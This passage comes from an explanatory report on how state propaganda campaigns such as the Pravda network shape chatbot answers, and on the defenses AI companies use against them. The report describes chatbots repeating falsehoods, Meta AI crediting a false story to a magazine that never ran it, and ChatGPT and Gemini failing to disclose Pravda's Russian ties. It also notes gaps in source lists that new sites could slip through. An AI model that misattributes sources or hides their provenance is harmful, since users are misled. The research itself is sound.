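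A study in *Nature*, which NPR also describes, comes closer to measuring the kind of influence Hanover seeks. Researchers found that models answered questions about China's government and leaders more favorably in Chinese than in English. They found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. This suggests that a state can shift the tone of a model's answers without getting it to repeat a particular falsehood.

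China has controlled most of what its media publish in Chinese for decades, while Israel has no such control over what people write about Gaza in English. Language also affects the results of the other audits. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard and found failure rates above 50 percent in Russian and Chinese, counting non-responses as failures. Hanover publishes in English, where it faces the most competition.

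### Defenses in deployed systems

AI companies say little about how they keep propaganda out of answers and publish almost no evidence of how well it works. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude has shown users low-quality sources and works to make them less likely. This is a form of demotion, but the company gave no figures. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Demoting such sources might therefore help, or they may appear more often in failed answers only because Claude can find little else on the hardest questions.

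Search systems can act on ratings and lists of suspect sites. NewsGuard rates news sites for reliability, and NPR matched its links against five databases of state-controlled or state-affiliated media, three of which cover only sites with ties to Russia. A company that relied on similar lists would catch much of the Pravda network but could easily miss a new Israeli site with an American-sounding name.

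Some fixes apply only to particular questions. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses, and DuckDuckGo said it continuously corrects answers that users flag. These changes evidently work for those queries, but a propagandist can switch to a new claim faster than a company can correct its answers about the old one.

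Chatbot companies used to rely more on refusals. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reports that a quarter of the 570 chatbot responses in NewsGuard's 2024 audit were refusals, but that by August 2025 the chatbots answered every prompt. Web search gave them current information but also exposed them to unreliable sources, and NewsGuard found that they became more prone to repeating falsehoods during breaking news. Refusal would be a poor defense against Hanover, since a chatbot that declined to discuss Gaza would also withhold UN and Reuters reporting.

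Warnings keep the information available, but their placement matters. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The caveat that it could not find official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. Wack doubts that a caveat so late in the answer helps much. DFRLab found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to disclose Pravda's links to Russia even when they cited reports proving those links.

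Caulfield recommends that users ask a chatbot to recheck the evidence and sources after its first answer, and says the second answer is usually better. He bases this advice on experience, not a controlled test, and the technique may work better for false claims than for slanted ones.

AI companies could check the sites their chatbots retrieve against FARA filings and name the foreign client whenever an answer cites a site run by a registered campaign. This would work only for campaigns that register, as Hanover's distributor did. None of the companies that answered NPR or the Washington Examiner mentioned doing this.
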